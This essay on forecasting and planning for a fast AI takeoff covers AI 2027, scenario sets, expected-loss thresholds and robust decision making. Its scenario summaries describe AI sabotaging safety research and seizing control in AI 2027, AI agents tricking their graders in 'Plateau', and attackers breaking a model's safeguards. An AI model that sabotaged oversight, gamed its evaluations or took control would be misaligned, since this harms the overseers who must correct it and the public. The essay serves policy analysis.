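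She may also have found that the majority relies on one source that doesn't support the conclusion. This is roughly Tadepalli's position. He can name the step where he disagrees and explain why a lot of new evidence shouldn't change his mind about it, since all of that evidence is about other steps. By the same reasoning, he would have to change his mind if AI started to improve quickly in fields where its makers have little data.

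An expert can't justify her forecast just by finding her own argument convincing, because the people who disagree with her find theirs convincing too. She also needs more justification for an extreme forecast. Suppose her forecast is 1% and a colleague's is 50%. If she accepts a 10% chance that the colleague has the better model, her probability should rise to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, almost six times her original figure. If the colleague accepts a 10% chance that her model is better, his forecast should fall only to about 45%. To stay below 2%, she must be about 98% sure that her model is better, and nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoffs that would support that confidence.

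She can still publish the 1%, as long as she labels it as her model's result and gives 5.9% as the probability she would act on. Other forecasters can then examine her argument on its own, and planners don't have to rely on it. Lifland and colleagues similarly publish "all-things-considered" forecasts next to the output of their simulations.

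## What scenarios add to probabilities

A government could accept a 35% chance of a fast takeoff before 2029 and still not know what it would have to decide, or by when. A scenario can help by describing one possible future as a chain of events, including how people respond to them.

A scenario tells a story about how events might unfold, which a forecast doesn't need to do, and it can leave out the probability that a forecast must give. A simulation run also follows a single path through time, but it includes only the quantities in its equations. The AI Futures Model, for example, can represent a laboratory running short of chips, but not the actions of a spy or a president. A plan sets out what someone should do, which may differ greatly from what anyone expects to happen.

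### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The best-known scenario of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Lifland summarised the plot for AXRP. Early in 2027, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain's AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within the year, with China only a few months behind. Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks them to the press, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. If OpenBrain keeps racing, AI ends up running everything and kills almost everyone in 2030. If OpenBrain slows down, it switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

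The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. It wrote the race ending first, without having aimed for it, then wrote the slowdown ending to try to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland adds that a single ending might have made the team seem more confident than it was.

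*AI 2027* set its takeoff in 2027 partly for convenience. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began in early 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). But nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and Lifland says that moving the takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting.

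A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. But many readers took the setting for a prediction. When the group published later dates from its new model, several newspapers compared them with 2027 and reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. They were comparing the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to late 2030.

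### What writing a story can reveal

Before settling on the published slowdown ending, the team tried for a while to write one in which humanity had more than two or three months to make AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that they had trouble finding a version with realistic geopolitics. A written scenario has to spell out steps that the phrase "slow down until it's safe" leaves out, including who restrains the leading company's rivals and what China gets in return.

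The group now uses this as a test for policies. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, and predicts that many proposals will fail this test. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, complains that rival proposals are abstract enough to fit many futures, which makes their contradictions hard to find. The test isn't foolproof, since a writer might fail for lack of imagination or succeed by assuming away the hard part.

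The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is open to the second criticism. It presents a plan as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies must make all AI research public, and dozens catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario simply assumes the government does what the group recommends.

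One reader of *AI 2040* objected that the scenario depends on politicians seeing AI and the rivalry with China as one problem by 2028, which they don't today. The reader also noticed that the United States never considers taking over the AI companies in the scenario, although it would have strong political reasons to. These objections don't affect most of the plan's technical content. They concern the politics of a long slowdown, which the team couldn't make realistic in 2025, and the scenario assumes cooperation without explaining how to get it.

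A story can also show that a decision has to come earlier than it seems. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain presents its new model to American officials in February 2027. The president considers nationalising the company, decides to wait, and adds security requirements to its government contract. The changes come too late, and China steals the model. A year earlier, protection against a foreign state had still been far off. The president might have learned from a probability distribution for the Automated Coder's arrival that time was short, but not that the security work had to start before any model looked worth stealing.

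### Scenarios that cover a range

Planners who read only *AI 2027* may not prepare for other scenarios, so the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a contrasting set. It listed 25 factors that could affect policy and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research as a whole at least three times as fast. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The Centre discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity.

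*Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In the "Plateau" scenario, companies run out of good data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest.

Comparing this scenario with *AI 2027* helps identify useful early signs. Coding agents are a routine tool for programmers by mid-2026 in "Plateau", and AI is also very good at coding in *AI 2027*, so a planner can learn almost nothing from their popularity about which future is coming. The pace of research is much more informative. In *AI 2027*, AI has made algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, whereas in "Plateau" progress is levelling off by the end of that year. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is strong evidence against "Plateau",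 at least on its original dates.

The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. Its scenarios therefore aren't a sample of likely futures, and if six of the ten endings contained a disaster, that wouldn't make a disaster 60% likely.

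### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo's group has graded *AI 2027* twice, in Lifland and Kokotajlo's February 2026 review and again in August. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he compared. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, agrees that its technical predictions are roughly on track but finds its political predictions weaker.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | What happened | Source |
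|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Lead of the top American company in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Todd |
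| Security at the leading company in mid-2026 | Good enough against criminal groups and insiders | Not yet that good | Lifland and colleagues |
| China's AI companies in mid-2026 | The state begins to merge them | Still competing | Nardo |

An overall grade depends on how the grader averages the results. The February figure, about 65% of the scenario's pace, was an average over categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These were higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In August the group put the pace at 70–90%. It said its biggest error was about public attention to AI, although it suspects the survey it chose was a poor measure.

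Nardo finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, and training runs costing more than $100 million. He also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, but the propaganda was milder than he had feared and the internet didn't divide. Forecasters can predict computing power fairly well by extending a trend, but they have no comparable trend for what a president will do.

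### The conjunction objection

A story is less likely than any single event in it. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten steps it is 11%.

Adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave higher probabilities. But both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both includes the suspension. Readers of a vivid scenario can easily make the same mistake.

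The 33% is correct if each 80% is the chance of that event given that the earlier ones happen. If each 80% is instead the event's chance considered separately, the chance that all five happen could be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how much the events tend to occur together.

Lifland doesn't dispute the basic point. He told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that the AI's particular goals in it had perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. He also explained why always choosing the most likely next event doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary will happen, but over the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one extraordinary event is 63%. A story made only of likely months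 would therefore be unusually calm. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still contained too few strange events.

Defenders of a detailed scenario can argue that it stands for a family of similar futures. Suppose an AI might end up with one of eight goals, each with a 10% chance, and any of them would lead it to seize control. A scenario that picks one of these goals will probably get the goal wrong, but together they give an 80% chance that the AI seizes control.

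This reply works for details that could change without changing the outcome, such as which newspaper gets the leaked memo in *AI 2027*. But if China never stole the model, it would be further behind, and the committee could slow down for longer. And a company only a month or two ahead of its American rivals, as the leader is in reality, can't pause for three months without losing its lead unless they pause too.

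If two of the five steps are replaceable, the family depends only on the other three, and its probability is 0.8³, or 51%, compared with 33% when all five are required. But the family can't grow much broader without becoming useless to a planner. During 2027 in the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, and the team thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. That range runs from about ten weeks to five years, and hardly any plan would suit both extremes.

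The record so far supports a range of futures with rapid technical progress much better than it supports one in which a committee vote decides a race between two governments. Both of the scenario's endings depend on that vote, so readers have more reason to trust the scenario's pace than either ending.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

Sarma and colleagues propose that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single estimate. The United States needs thorough plans for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if officials think such an event unlikely. Agencies should likewise plan for AI futures that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, especially those nobody is prepared for. Sarma and colleagues also argue that plans for difficult futures are often useful in easier ones.

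The proposal's big practical advantage is that officials can start work before experts like Erdil and Kokotajlo agree. It also addresses a weakness of forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether her actions would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected dates would shift under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement.

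But planners also have to divide limited resources. Suppose a ministry has one team of specialists, who could prevent $2 billion of damage in an early, fast takeoff or $500 million in a late, slow one. Preparing for the early takeoff saves more on average if it is more than a quarter as likely as the late one. If the probabilities are 10% for the early takeoff and 50% for the late one, preparing for the late one saves more ($250 million against $200 million). If they are 20% and 40%, preparing for the early one saves more ($400 million against $200 million). Both takeoffs are plausible and serious in either case, so planners can't choose between them on those grounds alone.

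Calling a future "plausible" is also an implicit judgment about its probability, since a planner has to exclude some futures as too unlikely. RAND's proposal is sound advice about which futures to think through, because a ministry can write several contingency plans. But when the plans need the same people or money, someone has to judge roughly how likely each future is. Sarma and colleagues allow for this by treating forecasts as one input among several. The Centre for Future Generations also recommends that governments combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

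### When a published scenario changes events

Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Unlike a weather forecast, a scenario about an AI race may affect what it predicts, because its readers may be able to start or stop the race.

A scenario is self-defeating if its readers prevent what it describes, for example by protecting a model that would otherwise have been stolen. Readers can also make a scenario self-fulfilling by helping to bring the events about. For example, a government that reads that its rival is about to race might decide to race first. The same scenario could have both effects on different readers.

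Suppose the chance of an international AI race would be 40% if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast alarms governments, lowering the chance by three percentage points for every ten points it gives to a race. If a forecaster publishes 40%, the chance falls to 28% and her forecast is wrong. To be correct, she would have to publish about 31%, because 40 − 0.3 × 31 is about 31. If publication instead encouraged governments to race, raising the chance by three points for every ten, the only correct forecast would be about 57%.

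Nobody knows how large such effects are for AI, or even their direction, so forecasters can't make this correction reliably. They can instead publish a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a race if governments adopt no new policies. People's reactions can't make that forecast wrong, but nobody will be able to check it if governments do adopt new policies.

Self-defeating scenarios are also hard to grade fairly, because a useful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards. Security at the leading companies was worse than *AI 2027* predicted, so that prediction doesn't have this problem. The group is openly trying to make *AI 2040* self-fulfilling. If governments ignore it, the plan will have failed to persuade them, but it might still have worked if they had followed it.

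### Building a small set

A planner can write a short scenario for each of the four combinations of early or late start and fast or slow takeoff. The planner should assign a probability to each combination rather than to the story written for it, so that readers don't have to believe the details and adding more of them doesn't change the probability.

The combinations must not overlap if their probabilities are to add up to 100%. Some scenario sets do overlap. The UK Government Office for Science built the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* from six critical uncertainties, and it expects the real future to contain elements of all five. Such scenarios are fine for testing a policy, but giving one of them a 20% chance would make little sense.

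At least one scenario should be uncomfortable for the people who will use it. For a government, this could be a fast takeoff that it discovers late because the laboratory told only a few officials what its AI could do. The set should also include a slow scenario, with dangers of its own. In one ending of "Plateau", a research group breaks the safeguards of a freely available model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online to launch a wave of automated attacks.

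The table uses the probabilities of the earlier forecaster who raised her chance of late ignition to 60%. The last column gives invented estimates of how likely one sign would be in each future: progress at a leading laboratory doubles again within a year without faster growth in its stock of chips.

| Future | Probability | Short scenario | Sign that would fit it | Chance of a second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
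| Early and fast | 32% | A laboratory automates its research and tells the government late | New models arrive sooner and improve by more each time | 60% |
| Early and slow | 8% | AI does most of the research but waits for experiments | Researchers' output rises much faster than the pace of progress | 20% |
| Late and fast | 12% | Progress stalls until someone finds a missing idea | One new method brings large gains on existing chips | 10% |
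| Late and slow | 48% | Data and money run short, and AI spreads gradually | Progress and spending both level off for several years | 10% |

If progress doubles again, the planner multiplies each probability by the chance in the last column and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The probability of the early and fast future rises from 32% to 72%, and that of the late and slow one falls from 48% to 18%. The sign becomes a trigger if the planner also decides in advance how to respond to it.

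The estimates will be rough. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, brought together about 20 people for *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* to answer questions linked to some 20 indicators. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned against treating the results as fully authoritative. Estimates like these can show that one future has become twice as likely, but not whether its chance is 32% or 35%.

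Each scenario also needs a date by which its sign should have appeared. The levelling-off in "Plateau" was expected by late 2026 and hasn't happened. A planner should therefore rewrite the scenario with later dates and assign a lower probability to the late and slow future, but keep it in the set.

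## Whether to prepare for a fast takeoff that may not be likely

A planner who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely still has to decide whether to prepare for one. The usual argument for preparing has four premises: a fast takeoff could happen soon, it would leave little time to respond, some preparations work only if made beforehand, and the harm to an unprepared society would far outweigh the effort of preparing. If all four are true, preparing is worthwhile even if the probability of a fast takeoff is modest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an agenda from Forethought, compares preparing to buying home insurance, which people have to do before the house is on fire.

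### The threshold

Suppose preparing means a certain loss of 1 but would cut the loss in a fast takeoff from 100 to 60. It prevents a loss of 40 if a fast takeoff happens and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates are both far above that.

But preparing may also occupy specialists who would otherwise have prevented a loss of 5 in a slow takeoff. If the probability of a fast takeoff is p, preparing then causes an average loss of 1 + 5(1 − p) and prevents an average loss of 40p. The two losses are equal when p is 6 ÷ 45, or about 13%. This falls within Erdil's range of 10–20% for a software-only singularity, so someone who shares his view can no longer be sure that preparing is worthwhile.

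### Whether it could happen soon

The first premise requires only that a fast takeoff is possible. Sceptics such as Naam mostly dispute how likely it is, which matters for the threshold but does not refute the premise.

On 28 September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave the premise prominent support. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft, and a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). A summary from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, cites Anthropic's report that by August AI was completing 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

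Dong (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the warning's central calculation. Progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and returns to research effort stayed near past estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues' lower estimate assumed that people would still do much of the research.

Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion far from certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists obstacles they acknowledge, including shortages of computing power and slow training runs. The list of authors is good evidence that well-informed people take the possibility seriously, but the warning doesn't show that a fast takeoff is more likely than not.

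### How much time people would have

Forethought's agenda illustrates the second premise by imagining the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

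The danger of a fast takeoff comes from technology speeding up while people still need as much time to think, negotiate and hold elections. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen faster. Ord adds that AI's abilities might also advance faster than the research meant to make it safe and the discussions inside the company building it.

These delays might also give people more time. Conitzer quotes an Anthropic essay arguing that such bottlenecks will still limit how fast things change for most people, because no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A superintelligence that has to wait for factories and clinical trials can't transform the economy in a month. But an AI doesn't need a factory to attack computer systems or help a small group take control of a government, so the premise is much more convincing for those dangers than for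 mass unemployment.

### What can't wait

An obvious objection to the third premise is that only the work of making AI safe has to happen before superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence is safe, people can ask it to solve their other problems, and if it isn't, those problems won't matter.

In its agenda, Forethought accepts that some problems can be left to more advanced AI. Searching by hand for new drugs makes less sense if AI will soon do it far better, and most work on controlling nanotechnology can probably wait. But other problems could arrive before the AI that might solve them. For example, a group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later.

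Some opportunities to prepare also disappear with delay. The United States and China could agree now that whichever gets superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Other measures are slow, since treaties take years to negotiate and officials need time to learn enough about AI to judge its advice.

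The agenda recommends starting several things early:

- building AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments, and letting civil servants use the best models
- deciding how AI should act when its instructions conflict, for example if a president orders something that may violate the constitution
- agreeing on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers
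- organising those researchers, who could refuse to work for reckless companies but will lose that influence once AI can replace them
- writing rules for the use of resources in space and for the treatment of AIs that might be conscious

The case for starting early is stronger for some of these preparations than for others. Researchers can threaten to strike only until AI takes over their jobs. Rules for conscious AIs, however, could turn out badly if people write them before they understand what they are regulating, so the agenda seems right to call mainly for research on that subject.

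### How the objections change the threshold

Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from too little preparation would be vivid and easy to blame on someone, whereas the harm from too much is spread out and hard to see. Rules written too early can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that people didn't pursue because of them. A rule can also look strict without controlling much. For example, in 2024 a group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that it is still unclear what would count as meaningful approval.

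The table changes the original example in four ways, first separately and then all at once.

| Assumption | Preparing pays if the chance of a fast takeoff is above |
|---|---|
| Preparing costs 1 and cuts the loss from 100 to 60 | 2.5% |
| It also uses specialists who would have saved 5 in a slow takeoff | 13% |
| It leaves behind bad rules that cost 3 if no fast takeoff comes | 9% |
| It has only one chance in four of working | 10% |
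| Preparing after a fast takeoff has visibly begun would still cut the loss to 70 | 9% |
| All four objections apply | 78% |

Any one of these objections alone leaves the probability threshold low enough for many forecasters to support preparation. Together, they nearly defeat the case for preparing, because the benefits shrink while the drawbacks grow. The argument that being unprepared would be worse than preparing unnecessarily therefore can't justify every measure. A small probability of a fast takeoff is enough to justify a measure that requires few resources, is likely to work, would be hard to improvise later and is easy to reverse. If the measure's benefits would also outweigh its drawbacks in a slow takeoff, it is worth doing even for someone who thinks a fast one is impossible.

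False alarms also make governments less likely to act on later warnings. Suppose a government prepares for a takeoff by 2028 that doesn't happen, and the chance that it acts on the next warning falls from 80% to 50%. If a fast takeoff is 30% likely later on, the lost trust adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 40 = 3.6 to the expected loss, well above what the original preparation added. Even a well-calibrated warning of a 20% chance will look mistaken four times out of five, so the problem is serious. Lifland and colleagues have already moved their dates later and then earlier again within a year. Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing the probability along with the warning, and governments can favour measures that are useful even if the alarm is false.

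Preparation might also make a fast takeoff more likely, for example by persuading a rival country to race. Suppose a fast takeoff would cause a loss of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening without preparation, for an average loss of 10. If preparing adds a loss of 1 whatever happens but reduces the loss from a fast takeoff to 60, it is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a fast takeoff by more than five percentage points. The risk of raising that chance is small for a hospital's emergency plan but could be large for a national programme to build superintelligence first.

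### Very large stakes

The loss could be far greater than 100 if an unprepared society might lose everything. If the loss is 100,000 and preparing still prevents 40% of it at a cost of 1, the threshold falls to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution.

Even if a fast takeoff would cause a large loss, each additional measure is worthwhile only if its own expected savings exceed its cost. Suppose three measures cost 1 unit each and, in a fast takeoff, the first would save 40 units, the second 5 more, and the third 1 more. The first is worthwhile if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 2.5%, and the second if it is above 20%. The third would break even only if a fast takeoff were certain.

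That answer fails if the stakes are so high that even a tiny reduction in the loss justifies great expense. But at such low probabilities, a planner would also have to count unlikely ways that preparing could cause a catastrophe, such as a future dictator taking over a safety agency. Nobody can estimate a probability like one in 40,000 accurately enough to know which risk is larger. The case for preparing is much more convincing when it relies on probabilities of 10% or more, which several forecasters defend with arguments that others can check.

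### The case for working on slower takeoffs

Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest timelines, most of the research they recommend would come too late. They conclude that institutions should start immediately and favour actions that they can complete quickly. The same fact could instead support concentrating on later or slower takeoffs, where work would have time to make a difference. Someone might prefer this even if they thought an early, fast takeoff was quite likely.

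Suppose a team can either write an emergency plan within a year or spend five years training specialists. The plan would prevent 4 units of harm in an early, fast takeoff and 2 in any other. The specialists would prevent none in an early, fast takeoff, because they wouldn't be ready, and 10 in any other. The team should train the specialists unless it thinks an early, fast takeoff is more than two-thirds likely.

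The answer changes if other people will do the slow work later anyway. If another team would start the same training in three years, today's team might add only 3 to what the specialists would save. Writing the emergency plan is then the better choice if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 20%. Later teams will also know more about the AI they are preparing for. The case for starting slow work now is therefore strongest for work that has to build up over a long time, such as a new scientific field, and weaker for training that could start at any point.

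This also limits the argument that slow measures must begin now. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate can't help with a takeoff two years from now, even if talks begin today. Starting today mainly helps if takeoff begins late, and it could help a great deal if that late takeoff is fast.

### What the warning and the calls for pacing propose

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far AI has automated research, to develop ways of slowing or stopping an explosion, and to prepare society for the effects. GovAI's summary gives examples of each. Auditors could work inside the leading companies, and AI research could be done on networks not connected to the internet. Governments could limit how fast AI's abilities grow and write emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI.

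Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found the letter too vague to act on and proposed a conditional version. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its chips and researchers towards safety work, defences, or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under this proposal, AI progress could still be much faster than it is today.

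IFP does not think present automation justifies such a slowdown. It recommends 23 preparatory measures, including at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The measures are meant to cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely, and to avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. Most seem to meet these criteria, but tighter controls on chip exports are harder to defend as low-risk. They could give the United States more time, but they might also intensify a race with China.

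IFP also fears that an unprepared government, under pressure in a crisis, might ban all new data centres, which would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind. The risk of bad rules, raised as an objection to preparing, can therefore apply to waiting too.

Lifland and colleagues go further. They want companies to pause or substantially slow development immediately, and then want an international agreement. They say this is urgent if the Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, as they now expect. They also argue that companies aren't on track to make such an AI safe and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Someone could accept their date but still reject a pause because she disagrees with them about safety.

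A pause delays new medicines and other benefits, so justifying it takes a higher probability of a fast takeoff. If a pause does 10 units of harm instead of 1 and prevents the same loss of 40, it is worthwhile when that probability is above 25%. If it does 20 units of harm, the threshold is 50%. Erdil's view that it is too early to pause but not too early to plan is consistent with these figures.

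| Proposal | Made by | Does it need a high probability of a fast takeoff soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report how much research AI does | GovAI | No, because the reports also help in a slow takeoff |
| Prepare for cyberattacks and pandemics | GovAI, IFP | No, because both are dangerous already |
| Let civil servants use the best AI | Forethought | No, because it improves their work anyway |
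| Develop technology to check that others keep an agreement | GovAI, IFP | No, but its value is greatest if governments may need to slow AI down |
| Slow down if research crosses an agreed threshold | IFP | No, because most of the cost comes only after the threshold |
| Pause or slow down now | Lifland and colleagues | Yes, unless there are other strong reasons to pause |
| Start the explosion earlier to make it gentler | Forethought | Yes, along with confidence that it would otherwise come later and faster |

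The proposals that need the least agreement about probabilities also seem to attract the most support. Field (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that almost all favoured transparency, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines. Governments could do much more to improve transparency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that the first transparency laws don't focus on this kind of research.

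The last row, improving algorithms now, is the strangest item on Forethought's list. It would leave fewer improvements for automated researchers to find later, so their feedback loop would run into a shortage of chips sooner. Progress would peak at a slower pace, and people would have longer to adjust. But if the takeoff was going to be slow anyway, improving algorithms early would only use up time for preparation, and nobody could reverse it.

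### When two parties must each decide

A company or country that would like to hold back may fear that a rival won't. Conitzer examines this with a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1, but each start causes the same expected damage to both parties. The table shows one party's result.

| Expected damage to each party | Neither starts | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Both start |
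|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per start | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 per start | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 per start | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 1.5 in total, however many start | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

At a damage of 0.25 per start, both parties start and both are better off. At 0.75, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each still does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. At 1.5, starting hurts a party more than it helps, so neither has a reason to start.

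In the last row, one party starting self-improvement is as dangerous as both starting it. That would be true if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Each party should then do whatever it expects the other to do. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other gains nothing by going without. He finds it odd that the tenants would end up in this situation, and suggests that they got used to small candles before the shop began to sell only large ones.

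The difference matters for an agreement to pause. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party gains by secretly breaking the agreement, so it needs inspections and penalties, while in the candle game a party wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does. The more dangerous both parties believe self-improvement to be, the less they need to trust each other. At a damage of 1.5, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other party starts is below one in three. At a damage of 10, it is the better choice if that chance is below 90%.

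Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between risks that add up and risks that don't. He also stresses that people don't yet understand the dangers well enough to say self-improvement is safe. Real rivals may disagree about which row they are in. A government that expects self-improvement to fizzle out will estimate the damage at near 0.25 and see no reason to hold back, whatever its rival promises. It might still accept a limit that applies only above a very high rate of progress, since it doesn't expect anyone to reach that rate.

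## Choosing plans that work across many dates and speeds

A government's advisers may never agree on the chance of a fast takeoff. The government could look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in many futures even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. It could instead average the advisers' probabilities and choose the plan that suits the average, but that plan may turn out badly whichever adviser is right.

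### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the world, what probabilities to put into it, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. A takeoff involves all three problems. Forecasters disagree about how the feedback loop works and how likely it is to run away, and people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether a smaller risk of catastrophe is worth a delay in new medicines.

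The standard way to choose a plan is to maximise expected value, or equivalently to minimise expected loss, as in the earlier examples. The chosen plan may still do terribly in a future that the experts considered unlikely, so how good the choice is depends heavily on whether their probabilities were right.

Lempert and colleagues consider probabilities only in the last step. They start with a plan that looks promising and have a computer search a large set of plausible futures for ones in which it fails. They change the plan to deal with the failures, then search again. Once they can't improve it further, they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for another plan to be the better choice.

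The researchers tried this on keeping economic growth from ruining the environment in the twenty-first century. Policies with a fixed level of effort did badly, because mild ones failed when the danger was serious and strict ones wasted money when it wasn't. A pollution target for 2010 worked better, but a computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and governments that stuck to the target wrecked those countries' economies. The researchers then kept the target but relaxed it whenever meeting it would cost more than 1% of a region's output. They named this plan "Safety Valve".

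They judged each plan by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan would have done. Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. Another plan did better in those 51, but to prefer that plan overall, someone would have to think each of the 51 nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, giving them a combined probability of a little under a fifth. People who could never agree on probabilities for dozens of separate inputs might still agree that a fifth is too high.

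This kind of analysis seems to be missing for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports finding no computational work of this type on AI governance, although the software exists. A simulation such as the AI Futures Model could generate the possible futures, but someone would have to add the government policies to be tested.

### Three plans in three worlds

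For a small version of the calculation, suppose a government can put most of its specialists and money into preparing for a fast takeoff now (the all-in plan), do nothing until the danger is obvious (waiting), or start the work that takes longest now and hold the rest of the budget until it sees certain signs (the staged plan). The losses in the table are invented, and the regret is in brackets.

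| Plan | Early and fast | Early and slow | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in | 40 (0) | 30 (5) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Waiting | 100 (60) | 40 (15) | 10 (0) | 60 |
| Staged | 55 (15) | 25 (0) | 15 (5) | 15 |

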